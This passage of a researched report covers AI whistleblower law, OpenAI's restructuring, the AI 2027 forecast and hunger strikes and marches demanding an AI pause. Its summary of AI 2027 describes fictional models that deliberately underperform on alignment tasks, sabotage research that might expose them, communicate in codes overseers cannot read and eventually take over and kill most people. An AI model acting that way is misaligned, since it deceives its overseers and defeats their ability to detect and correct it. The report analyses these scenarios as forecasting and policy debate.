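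Even a victory at the SEC would have helped only some employees. The SEC enforces securities law, so its rules could protect someone who reported that a lab had lied to investors about safety, but would do little for someone who reported that a lab was building something dangerous and had told investors the truth about it.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, proposed a more direct solution in May 2025, when he introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would protect people who report dangers from AI even if nobody has broken the law. His office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements as a reason for the bill.

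The bill covers reports of two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could allow someone to steal state-of-the-art AI. Saunders's allegation that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have taken its most advanced models would fit this definition well. An "AI violation" is either an AI-related breach of federal law or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Whistleblowers would be protected even if they turned out to be wrong, as long as they reasonably believed that the problem existed.

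Current and former employees and independent contractors would qualify. An employer could not fire, threaten or blacklist them for a protected report, or treat them worse after they left. The protection after leaving might stop a company from taking back a former employee's equity as punishment for speaking to Congress. No contract could waive these rights, including one that required private arbitration before a lawsuit.

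A whistleblower who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Labor Department took more than 180 days to decide, the whistleblower could go to federal court and ask for a jury. A whistleblower who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that included legal costs.

The rules for proving retaliation could matter as much as the remedies. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that hardly anyone can prove retaliation in such cases, and that other employees notice.

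The bill borrows its burdens of proof from the law that protects aviation whistleblowers. Employees would have to show that their report contributed to the punishment, but not that it was the only cause. The employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. This would put much of the burden on the company, which holds most of the records.

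The bill is still narrower than what the 2024 signatories requested. It protects people who report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or people inside the company who can act on the information, but not people who take the same information to a newspaper. Sayidali and colleagues open their article with Kokotajlo's choice between nearly $2 million in equity and the freedom to warn the public. The bill would have protected him in going to Congress but would not have given him a right to warn the public.

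The phrase "substantial and specific" could also exclude some of the critics' deepest worries. A report that a particular model helps users make a pathogen describes a specific danger, but a report that the race to build superintelligence will probably end badly may not. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal law has used the phrase for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. Those precedents should help with reports about existing systems, though judges have little experience applying the phrase to systems nobody has built.

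Congress has been slow to act. The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee on the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* records no further progress. Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman in support of the bill, but only one of the committee's 23 members had co-sponsored it.

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. That seemed to be the protections' best chance of a vote. But on 23 July the Senate withdrew a motion to begin considering the bill, according to BillTrack50. On 20 August Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to adopt the protections.

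A broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, appeared in the House of Representatives in June. The discussion draft, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would turn leading state rules on transparency, audits and retaliation against whistleblowers into national standards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that it would also restrict state laws for three years. The draft would protect employees in states that now have no whistleblower protections, but states that wanted stronger rules might have to wait.

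### California's SB 53

California acted before Congress with SB 53, a transparency law that has protected AI whistleblowers since January 2026. It bars frontier developers from using any policy or contract to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic risk, and from retaliating against those who do. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) lists the people they may tell: the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem.

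SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents when they report catastrophic risks, even if the developer has broken no law. Other employees depend mainly on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal acts. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this general law now also protects any employee who reports that a developer has ignored its new safety duties under SB 53, because ignoring them is illegal.

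This part of SB 53 protects an employee's report of a danger only if the risk is "foreseeable and material", according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025), and meets the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A report that a model was likely to kill ten people might therefore be protected under the federal bill but not under this provision. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal test because nobody can estimate the harm from frontier AI precisely.

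Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company (California Legislature). This partly grants the 2024 request, but the signatories had wanted the channel to reach regulators and independent experts too. Employees who successfully sue over retaliation can recover their legal fees. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the internal channel and a requirement that companies post workplace notices of employees' rights, but found the protections inadequate overall.

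Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They removed contractors from its whistleblower protections and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis. *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, published by the San Francisco Public Press, quotes one supporter of the original provisions as saying that the final law covered "only certain people that work in certain parts of an AI company". Other safety organisations, some with funding from AI firms, warned that requiring too much transparency could make it harder for companies to compete.

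Anthropic supported the bill, which suggests that it expected the protections to be tolerable, though this does not make them worthless to employees. A frontier lab can accept disclosure rules even if it would not accept a limit on training, especially if its rivals have to follow the same rules.

In the opinion piece *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch argued that the protections looked too weak as written but that the state could improve them by how it interprets the law. Much may depend on how certain an employee has to be that a risk is catastrophic. An engineer who sees one worrying test result may not know what other teams have found, and could lose protection by misjudging the risk.

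LawAI notes that the law also applies only to people whose employment falls under Californian law. This excludes many employees of Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Like the federal bill, SB 53 provides no general right to publish confidential information, even if the company and the government have both ignored a warning. The 2024 signatories had wanted protection in that situation.

### The campaign against OpenAI's restructuring

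In 2025 former OpenAI employees also opposed the company's planned restructuring, which would have ended a nonprofit's control of its profit-making business. In April, twelve of them asked to file an amicus brief, a written argument from people who are not parties to a case, in Elon Musk's lawsuit. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request for them.

Less than two weeks later, more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) names five people who took part in both efforts: Adler, Kokotajlo, Hilton, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry. Kokotajlo and Hilton had also signed the Right to Warn letter, where they argued that special corporate structures were not enough to overcome the financial incentives to avoid oversight. They could believe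 that and still think OpenAI's structure was worth keeping until something better existed.

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to approve the plan. California's supervises charitable assets in the state, and Delaware's had a say because the nonprofit was incorporated there. OpenAI also had to finish the restructuring by the end of the year to receive all of a $40 billion investment round led by the Japanese company SoftBank.

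The letter's signatories urged the two attorneys general to "halt" the restructuring, demand more information and keep the nonprofit in control. The restructuring was a change of ownership and governance. If the attorneys general had agreed, OpenAI could still have trained its next model, provided that the nonprofit remained in charge. The letter therefore doesn't count as a call by former employees to halt AI development.

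OpenAI answered that the changes would strengthen the nonprofit. It said the business would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. It added that Anthropic had the same legal form and that some of the former employees now worked there. The letter's organisers replied that none of the signatories from OpenAI worked at Anthropic. Markov, who had given the court a declaration in Musk's case, did work there but had not signed the letter.

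The critics got part of what they wanted. In May 2025 OpenAI abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and in October it completed a revised restructuring after both attorneys general agreed not to object. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the business's directors and received a stake of about 26 per cent. The former employees' contribution is hard to judge because the attorneys general had their own concerns and other groups had also objected.

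The terms agreed with the attorneys general also gave the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee authority to stop OpenAI from releasing a model, which is a limited halt on one company's product. The committee's members sit on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, so the public still depends on people inside the organisation to decide when a danger is serious enough to block a release.

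## The AI 2027 forecast and what its authors first recommended

In April 2025, the month he joined the court filing in Musk's case, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published a forecast called *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to stop using a dangerous model. In one of the two endings, AI kills almost everyone. Kokotajlo and his co-authors did not call for a halt. They said they were trying to predict the future accurately and would publish their recommendations later.

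### How the authors built the scenario

At OpenAI, Kokotajlo wrote detailed internal reports about how a race to AGI might unfold, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). *AI 2027* was a public version of that kind of work. His main partners were Eli Lifland, a forecaster who ranked first on a leaderboard run by the research organisation RAND, and Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advisory group. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. Scott Alexander, who announced the project in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, volunteered to rewrite the drafts so that people would want to finish them.

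To write *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and began again, many times. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that they relied more on judgement, because they expected AI to speed up the research that produces those trends. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players acted out the decisions of governments and companies, and took comments from more than 100 people, according to the AI Futures Project's web edition.

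In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario that anticipated American controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason step by step. It also got many things wrong, as AI 2027's authors acknowledged. Its successes are a reason to read AI 2027 carefully, but they are weak evidence that the new forecast is right, because it covers a period in which its authors expected trends to break.

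Kokotajlo told Lawfare that each step was the authors' best guess at the most likely continuation. Lifland gave a more careful account in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP. A forecaster who always picks the most likely event for the coming month will describe a world where nothing strange happens. But an event with a 3 per cent chance each month has about a two-in-three chance of happening within three years. So the authors included some individually improbable upheavals. Lifland recalled giving the AI's exact goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. A wrong detail is therefore weak evidence against the forecast, which depends much more on its claims about the pace of progress and whether alignment fails.

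### From coding to superintelligence

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which trains its models above all to speed up AI research. AI 2027 measures the effect with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, and the rest comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about five times faster.

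| Date in the scenario | What AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 codes quickly but needs careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any human, and faster and more cheaply | 4 |
| June 2027 | Teams of Agent-3 copies do most of OpenBrain's research | 10 |
| August 2027 | AI surpasses the best humans at every part of AI research | 25 |
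| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at about 50 times human speed | 50 |

In the AI 2027 scenario, coding comes first partly because a computer can check whether a program works, which makes the skill easier to train. By March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. Research goes only four times faster because someone still has to choose which experiments to run, and every experiment takes chips and time.

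Once coding is automated, OpenBrain trains Agent-3 in the skills it lacks, such as judging which ideas are promising and working in large teams. By June, most of the company's human researchers have nothing useful to add. Agent-4, which arrives in September, is better at AI research than any person. In the ending where the company keeps racing, Agent-4's successor reaches superintelligence by December.

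AI 2027 estimates how long each stage would take by starting with the time human researchers would need on their own, then shortening it to account for help from AI. Very fast progress might not last long. If human researchers would run out of big improvements in five to ten years, AI that made progress 100 times faster would run out in roughly 18 to 37 days. AI 2027 also says that the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold about five times faster or slower. That range matters for policy because governments could do much more in five years than in one.

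In the scenario, OpenBrain fails to keep its models aligned. It follows the plan that Leike and Sutskever published for the Superalignment team in 2023, using each model to help align the next. Its training rewards behaviour that looks good to the supervisor, which is the flaw Saunders described to the Senate. Agent-3 becomes dishonest wherever nobody can check its answers, but it does not plot against the company. Agent-4 does plot against it, sabotaging the research most likely to expose the plot and planning to make its successor loyal to itself.

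OpenBrain struggles to notice, partly because from March 2027 its models stop reasoning in written English and use internal codes that people cannot read. AI 2027 acknowledges that its story would be considerably more hopeful if the first AI systems to automate research still reasoned in readable and mostly honest English.

### The vote that separates the two endings

In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, and by the autumn China's leading AI project is only two months behind. OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. It does better at some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to its workings, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. The team wants to shelve Agent-4 and return to Agent-3. Company leaders reply that the evidence is circumstantial and that stopping could give China the lead.

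In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Amid public outrage, the government sets up a committee with OpenBrain's leaders to oversee the company. The ending depends on whether the committee votes to keep using Agent-4.

In the AI Futures Project's race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. China offers large concessions for a treaty to pause AI development, but American leaders refuse because they think they are winning. Both countries later hand their armies and factories to AI. The American and Chinese systems, both misaligned, agree on a joint successor, which releases biological weapons in mid-2030 once its robots can run the economy without people.

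The authors were unsure about this last step. Lifland told AXRP that he thought it less than 50 per cent likely that misaligned AI would kill everyone, since keeping humans alive would take so few of its resources, and that many of the authors put the likelihood close to 50 per cent when they wrote the scenario.

In the slowdown ending, the committee instead votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the private channel through which copies of Agent-4 communicate, brings in outside alignment researchers and questions isolated copies until their stories contradict one another, which gives it enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. It then trains Safer-1, a weaker model that reasons in English, and uses what it learns from reading that reasoning to build aligned successors. To protect its position, the government shuts down rival American projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain,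 whose share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

This slowdown is brief. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, about four months later than in the race ending, while the United States is still racing China. The two countries consider pausing AI development in December 2027 but cannot agree, and no coordinated pause or full halt happens in this ending. In the summer of 2028, they sign a treaty that their AI systems negotiated. Humans keep control of the AI, but a small committee holds enormous power, and the authors thought it might either share that power or seize it permanently.

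### What the authors recommended in 2025

The AI Futures Project said that *AI 2027* was "not a recommendation or exhortation". The group expressed one clear preference, that the committee in the scenario should vote to slow down, but it did not endorse many of the later decisions in either ending. It thought the slowdown ending made optimistic assumptions about alignment and relied on luck, and it promised that its eventual policy proposals would look quite different. It published those in 2026 as Plan A, a proposal to delay superintelligence.

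In the meantime they referred readers to an op-ed, apparently *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, which Kokotajlo had written with the policy analyst Dean Ball for TIME in October 2024. Kokotajlo and Ball wanted labs to tell the public when a model first reached a major new capability, and to publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. Labs would also publish their safety cases (their arguments that a model won't cause a catastrophe), with commercial secrets removed. The fourth measure was legal protection for whistleblowers.

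All of these proposals were for disclosure. Regulators would not have to approve the safety cases, so a lab could keep training even if its argument convinced nobody. Ball and Kokotajlo disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had just vetoed, and they chose transparency partly because it could win wider support. The op-ed was a joint statement, like the Right to Warn letter, so it does not reliably show how strict a policy Kokotajlo would have accepted.

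In AI 2027's own scenario, disclosure isn't enough to prevent the race ending. The whistleblower's leak happens in both endings and forces the government to take part in the decision, but the committee can still vote either way. Someone who thinks the race ending is likely would seem to need a policy for what happens after the leak.

Lifland told AXRP that one reason to publish a forecast was that many people had warned that AI might take over, but hardly anyone had worked through how. He said a concrete story would also give critics something specific to dispute and reach readers who would never finish an abstract argument. The authors added the second ending partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were.

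He also said the authors spent a while on a better ending, in which the world slows down long enough to survive even if alignment takes much more than two or three months, but they could not make the politics realistic. They could see why the world might need a long pause, but they could not yet describe how governments would come to agree on one. This is probably an important part of why they did not call for one in 2025.

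### Aschenbrenner's similar forecast and opposite policy

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024 over an alleged leak that he said was harmless. That June, the same month as the Right to Warn letter, he published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay that forecast AGI by about 2027. He extended the trends in computing power and algorithms, each improving about threefold a year, and added the gains from turning chatbots into agents that can work by themselves. He expected automated researchers to then make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and superintelligence to follow before the end of the decade.

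Aschenbrenner also accused the labs of neglecting security, so he counts as an insider critic. But he concluded that the United States had to reach AGI first. He wanted labs to protect their secrets from Chinese spies, companies to build their data centres in America or allied democracies, and the government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He took alignment seriously and considered it solvable, and he thought a comfortable lead over China would give researchers time to solve it.

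*AI 2027* also holds that a lead could be used to gain time. In its slowdown ending, OpenBrain uses its lead to work on alignment, and the government concentrates computing power in a single project, much as Aschenbrenner had proposed. But the forecast expresses doubt that the people in charge would choose to use a lead this way. In the race ending, they treat a two-month lead as the argument against stopping and a three-month lead as the argument against a treaty.

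The dispute therefore has little to do with when superintelligence will arrive. Someone who fears a Chinese victory more than misaligned AI can accept the whole timetable in *AI 2027* and want to speed up AI development. We can't infer which policy a former employee will support from their expectation that superintelligence will arrive within a few years.

### The dispute over the timeline model

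The date in the title began as Kokotajlo's own judgement: Lifland told AXRP that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for AGI when the team started writing in 2024. Kokotajlo thought AI mainly lacked the ability to carry out long tasks, and that far more training on such tasks might supply it. The timeline model published with the scenario came later and mostly explained the authors' reasoning. It relied heavily on work by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a software task's length by how long it takes a skilled human, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, which it calls the model's "time horizon". METR found that time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. The authors calculated that if the trend kept accelerating, by March 2027 AI could succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that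 take people years.

Critics focused on the assumption of acceleration. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal argued that AI 2027 had little evidence for it. A simplified version of the model shows why the assumption matters so much. Suppose the time horizon takes four months to double, and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The doublings take 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 months and so on, so even an infinite number of them takes only 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, whether AI starts with tasks that take a second or a day. If each doubling takes only 1 per cent less time, the total is 400 months, or more than 33 years.

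Lifland replied that the time horizon must eventually become infinite, because an AI that is better than people at everything will succeed at tasks of any length. An ordinary exponential curve never reaches infinity, so progress has to become faster than exponential at some point. He also argued that a worker who can complete a 100-year project needs few new skills for a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many.

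This is a reasonable argument that the curve will eventually bend upwards, but it doesn't establish when. Lifland called the difficulty of setting the curve's shape one of the method's biggest limitations. He originally gave 45 per cent weight each to accelerating and steady exponential growth, and the remaining 10 per cent to slower growth. He later raised the weight on acceleration to about 90 per cent, but said his belief in it did not depend much on past data, so those data can do little to reassure a sceptic.

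The authors accepted several of the specific criticisms. In July 2025 they made changes to the model that moved its median forecast, the date with equal modeled odds of being too early or too late, a year and a half later. In December they replaced a graph because they had generated the original curve incorrectly. Lifland still thought titotal had been too dismissive of this kind of forecasting in general.

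Many readers also mistook the title for a firm prediction. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but when they published, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was around 2031. They defined AGI as AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a stricter definition than OpenAI's. In November 2025 they added a note to the web edition to correct the misunderstanding.

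### Later dates, then earlier ones

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model with later dates. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved to 2030 and Lifland's to 2035. The dates are this late partly because labs cannot keep multiplying their spending and staff at the current rate into the 2030s, so progress should slow if AGI does not arrive soon. Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

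Kokotajlo soon moved his forecasts earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. A lab has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. By July 2026, his median for fully automating AI research was the end of 2028.

That summer the AI Futures Project also tried to rely less on time horizons. Its preferred alternative starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers worked twice as fast with AI, that the gain beyond normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. By these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and points to an automated coder in spring 2028.

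The starting figure is very uncertain. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees put their average speed-up at fourfold, while a METR study measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thought its result was too low because enthusiastic users of AI were less likely to take part. A third method, based on the revenue of AI companies, gave a similar date. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledged they might have been biased towards confirming their existing views.

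The authors also graded their own original scenario and found that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace. Their chapter for early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", held up well, judging by Claude's share of Anthropic's code. So did the estimate that China's best models would be about six months behind, since the measured gap was around seven. They had been too optimistic about security at the labs, and AI's effect on the speed of research was further behind schedule than most other measures. Their largest error was about public opinion, where the survey they had chosen showed no increase in how important people considered AI. The latest round of grading left out their benchmark predictions for mid-2025.

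They also judged that they had been wrong about China. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and directs most new chips to them, but the authors had seen no sign of this. The error affects more than the timetable, because in the race ending the committee keeps using Agent-4 out of fear that a Chinese project is close behind.

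## The 2025 hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In September 2025, five months after *AI 2027* appeared, four men in three countries went on hunger strike to protest against the race to build AI that outperforms people. Three sat outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. None of the four is known to have worked at a frontier lab, so they had no exit contract to honour and no equity to lose. Yet only one demanded that a lab stop even if its rivals did not.

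### The four fasts

On 1 September, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes, according to SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. He was 45 and a former jeweller from Florida, according to Washingtonian's *DC's "Bridge Guy" Speaks!* (2026). In 2022 he had fasted for two weeks to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. He had later founded Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, and police had arrested him for barricading OpenAI's doors.

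Michaël Trazzi began his fast outside DeepMind's London office on Friday 5 September. In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London*, he recounted that he had studied computer science and AI in Paris, worked as a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied threats to human survival, and then moved into podcasts and documentaries about AI safety. Denys Sheremet, a student from Amsterdam, flew in to join him two days later. Reichstadter told Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, that the men had not coordinated their protests beforehand.

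Trazzi fasted for about a week, having planned on one to three weeks. Accounts differ on the length, but he wrote on X on Thursday 11 September that his strike was over. He had fainted, and two doctors had advised him to stop. Sheremet continued until 23 September, for 16 days in all.

The fourth striker was Samuel Shadrach, a 24-year-old engineering graduate from Bengaluru who had completed a training programme in AI safety. He streamed his fast on YouTube. ThePrint's *An IIT & Berkeley graduate is fasting to stop AI takeover* reported that he was on day 13 when Reichstadter was on day 23. He had committed to fasting for at least 18 days, and offered to protest in person if someone could solve his visa problems and find $20,000.

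### What each striker asked for

| Striker | Addressed to | Demand | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichstadter | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei | Stop endangering lives through AI development now; use the company's resources to end the global race; explain what gives Amodei the right to risk people's lives | Closest to a full halt, starting with one company |
| Trazzi, joined by Sheremet | Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive | Promise publicly to stop developing frontier models if the other major AI companies agree to do the same | Coordinated pause |
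| Shadrach | Governments, especially the United States and China | Sign binding treaties to stop the development of superintelligence | Prohibition of superintelligence, with no stated conditions for lifting it |

Reichstadter's demand only partly fits the definition of a full halt. According to *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025), he objected to "fully general superhuman systems" but thought that "very limited systems" could do great things. Still, frontier labs exist to build general systems, and he wanted Anthropic to stop at once without waiting for anyone else.

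He would have ended his fast for less than a halt. He told Wilkins that his goal was "to either stop work, or receive an explanation", and he had given a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting. Anthropic could have given him an explanation in an afternoon and continued training its next model.

In his announcement, Trazzi asked DeepMind to halt development on the condition that its rivals agreed to do the same. As with any coordinated pause, DeepMind would not have had to stop anything until they agreed. Some coverage described the demand as a halt to new model releases, which would have been a weaker promise. Trazzi was most afraid of AI that automates its own research, and this could happen inside a lab that had released nothing for a year.

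### What the labs and their staff did

Anthropic had not responded publicly by the time the SF Standard spoke to Reichstadter, almost two weeks into his fast. While the protesters were outside his office, Hassabis did not make the promise Trazzi wanted.

Reichstadter also hoped to reach Anthropic's staff. He told Sheremet the biblical story in which Abraham persuades God to spare Sodom if ten righteous people live there, and added, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic."

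In London, Trazzi wrote that employees of Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony had expressed support in the street. He later reported many comments from friends at DeepMind about a documentary he made on the strike. The evidence of support inside DeepMind comes from Trazzi, who did not name the employees. It may well be accurate, since dozens of DeepMind staff had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. But private encouragement carries little risk for an employee, and some people who discussed the strike online doubted that it would lead to anything more. They pointed out that some DeepMind researchers already thought extinction very likely and had kept working there.

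### Hassabis's answer at Davos

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if every other big AI company was willing to pause. He replied, "I think so", according to an extract from Robert Wright's newsletter in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

Trazzi, in *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter*, described Hassabis's remark as the main impact of his documentary, which had come out about two weeks earlier and drawn 87,000 views. He assumed that people inside DeepMind had watched the documentary, and that this had either pressured Hassabis into making the remark or led to the journalist's question. Stop The AI Race, the protest group Trazzi later organised, noted that a conditional pause had been the main request of the 2025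 protest.

The timing is the only public evidence that the strike or the film influenced Hassabis. He told Chang that he was already on record about what he wanted and that he had always dreamed of the labs collaborating scientifically as AGI approached, so he might have given the same answer without the strike.

His answer also fell short of Trazzi's demand for a commitment that DeepMind would stop. Hassabis said only that he thought he would advocate a pause under conditions that did not exist. Trazzi wrote that Hassabis had "said he would pause", but Stop The AI Race more accurately described him as "open to" a conditional pause. When Trazzi organised further marches in 2026, he stressed that a chief executive's expectations were not commitments.

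Hassabis became more specific that July. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed an American standards body, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Labs would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs. He told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that he hoped to have it operating before the end of the year.

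The proposal was mainly for oversight, with some control over the pace of development. At Davos, Hassabis had accepted the idea of a pause if everyone else was willing, and now he was suggesting who might get the others to agree. He still did not say what would trigger a slowdown, or promise that DeepMind would join a slowdown before the body existed.

Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August during a wider restructuring (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*), so a promise from him would carry less authority now than when Trazzi was outside his office. The following month, amid the debate over an AI slowdown, he said that the details of a proposal from Amodei needed refining but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, 2026, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

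### Whether hunger strikes help

Some of the harshest criticism of the strikes came from people who also feared extinction. One of them argued that a hunger strike can work when its demand is just and the target must either give in or look like a villain, but that the strikers also need a sound strategy and supporters. The critic thought a few outsiders could not make Anthropic abandon its main business this way, and that the company would suffer little for ignoring a hunger strike because the American press rarely covers them widely.

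Another critic, who spoke to Trazzi before his hunger strike, thought the threat made no sense. The critic argued that the company can wait if a striker is not prepared to die, and that if he is, the movement loses someone who could have done more good alive while the company still has no reason to change course.

Trazzi answered that most of these objections applied to Reichstadter's strike. He had not called Hassabis a villain, and he had chosen a demand he thought DeepMind could grant, given what Hassabis had already said about safety. He had given three interviews in a day. He was monitoring his health, and medics nearby could help. He also said he felt empowered by being completely honest about what he thought DeepMind should do.

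His critics also argued that DeepMind's promise would never take effect, because the other labs would almost certainly not agree to stop unless the American government made them. They thought it would be better to ask the labs to lobby the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same. A more sympathetic participant replied that the demand was clever for that reason, since DeepMind could accept it while giving up almost nothing, and campaigners would gain a valuable public statement.

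The Davos remark gives both sides some support. Trazzi got much of the statement he wanted, whether or not the strike prompted it, and campaigners have quoted it since. But as the critics had predicted, no lab slowed down because of it.

Research on protest also leaves it unclear whether hunger strikes work. One contributor to *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, a discussion among effective altruists, had reviewed the evidence on large nonviolent protests and was about 90 per cent confident that they work, but was very unsure about hunger strikes, which might be too different for that evidence to apply. Another contributor did not want to draw more attention to hunger strikes, a reasonable worry since Reichstadter's example had inspired Trazzi to fast until he fainted.

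PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a global pause on frontier AI, said it was not behind the strikes. It expressed great respect for the men but thought it was hard to know which tactics were most effective.

### The street protests of 2026

The marches that followed mostly adopted Trazzi's conditional demand. On 28 February 2026 more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta to demand that chief executives publicly support a pause. PauseAI (2026), one of the organisers, cited Hassabis's support in principle and called on the other chief executives to do the same.

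Stop The AI Race took the same idea to San Francisco on 21 March, shortly after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Trazzi expected about 140 people to march on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported that dozens gathered outside Anthropic. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that such a hedged demand "can only rally so many people", and that worries about jobs, children and surveillance would attract far more. But the demand's precision appealed to Sloan, who wrote in *Stop AI march* that a march against AI in general would not have been worth joining, whereas this one had a clear objective that the companies could conceivably meet.

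By the next march, on 11 July, Trazzi's coalition included 13 groups, and the demand now required China to stop as well. Hunter (2026) reported in *Photos* that hundreds protested at the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

After Amodei and Altman both called for government intervention to control the pace of frontier AI development, Trazzi announced a march to San Francisco's City Hall. He wanted the mayor and the board of supervisors to declare an emergency and enforce a pause on frontier development within the city. Unlike the coordinated pause he had sought before, this one would bind labs in San Francisco even if their rivals elsewhere kept going. It also brought Trazzi closer to the position of his 2025 critics, who had told him that only a government could make the labs stop.

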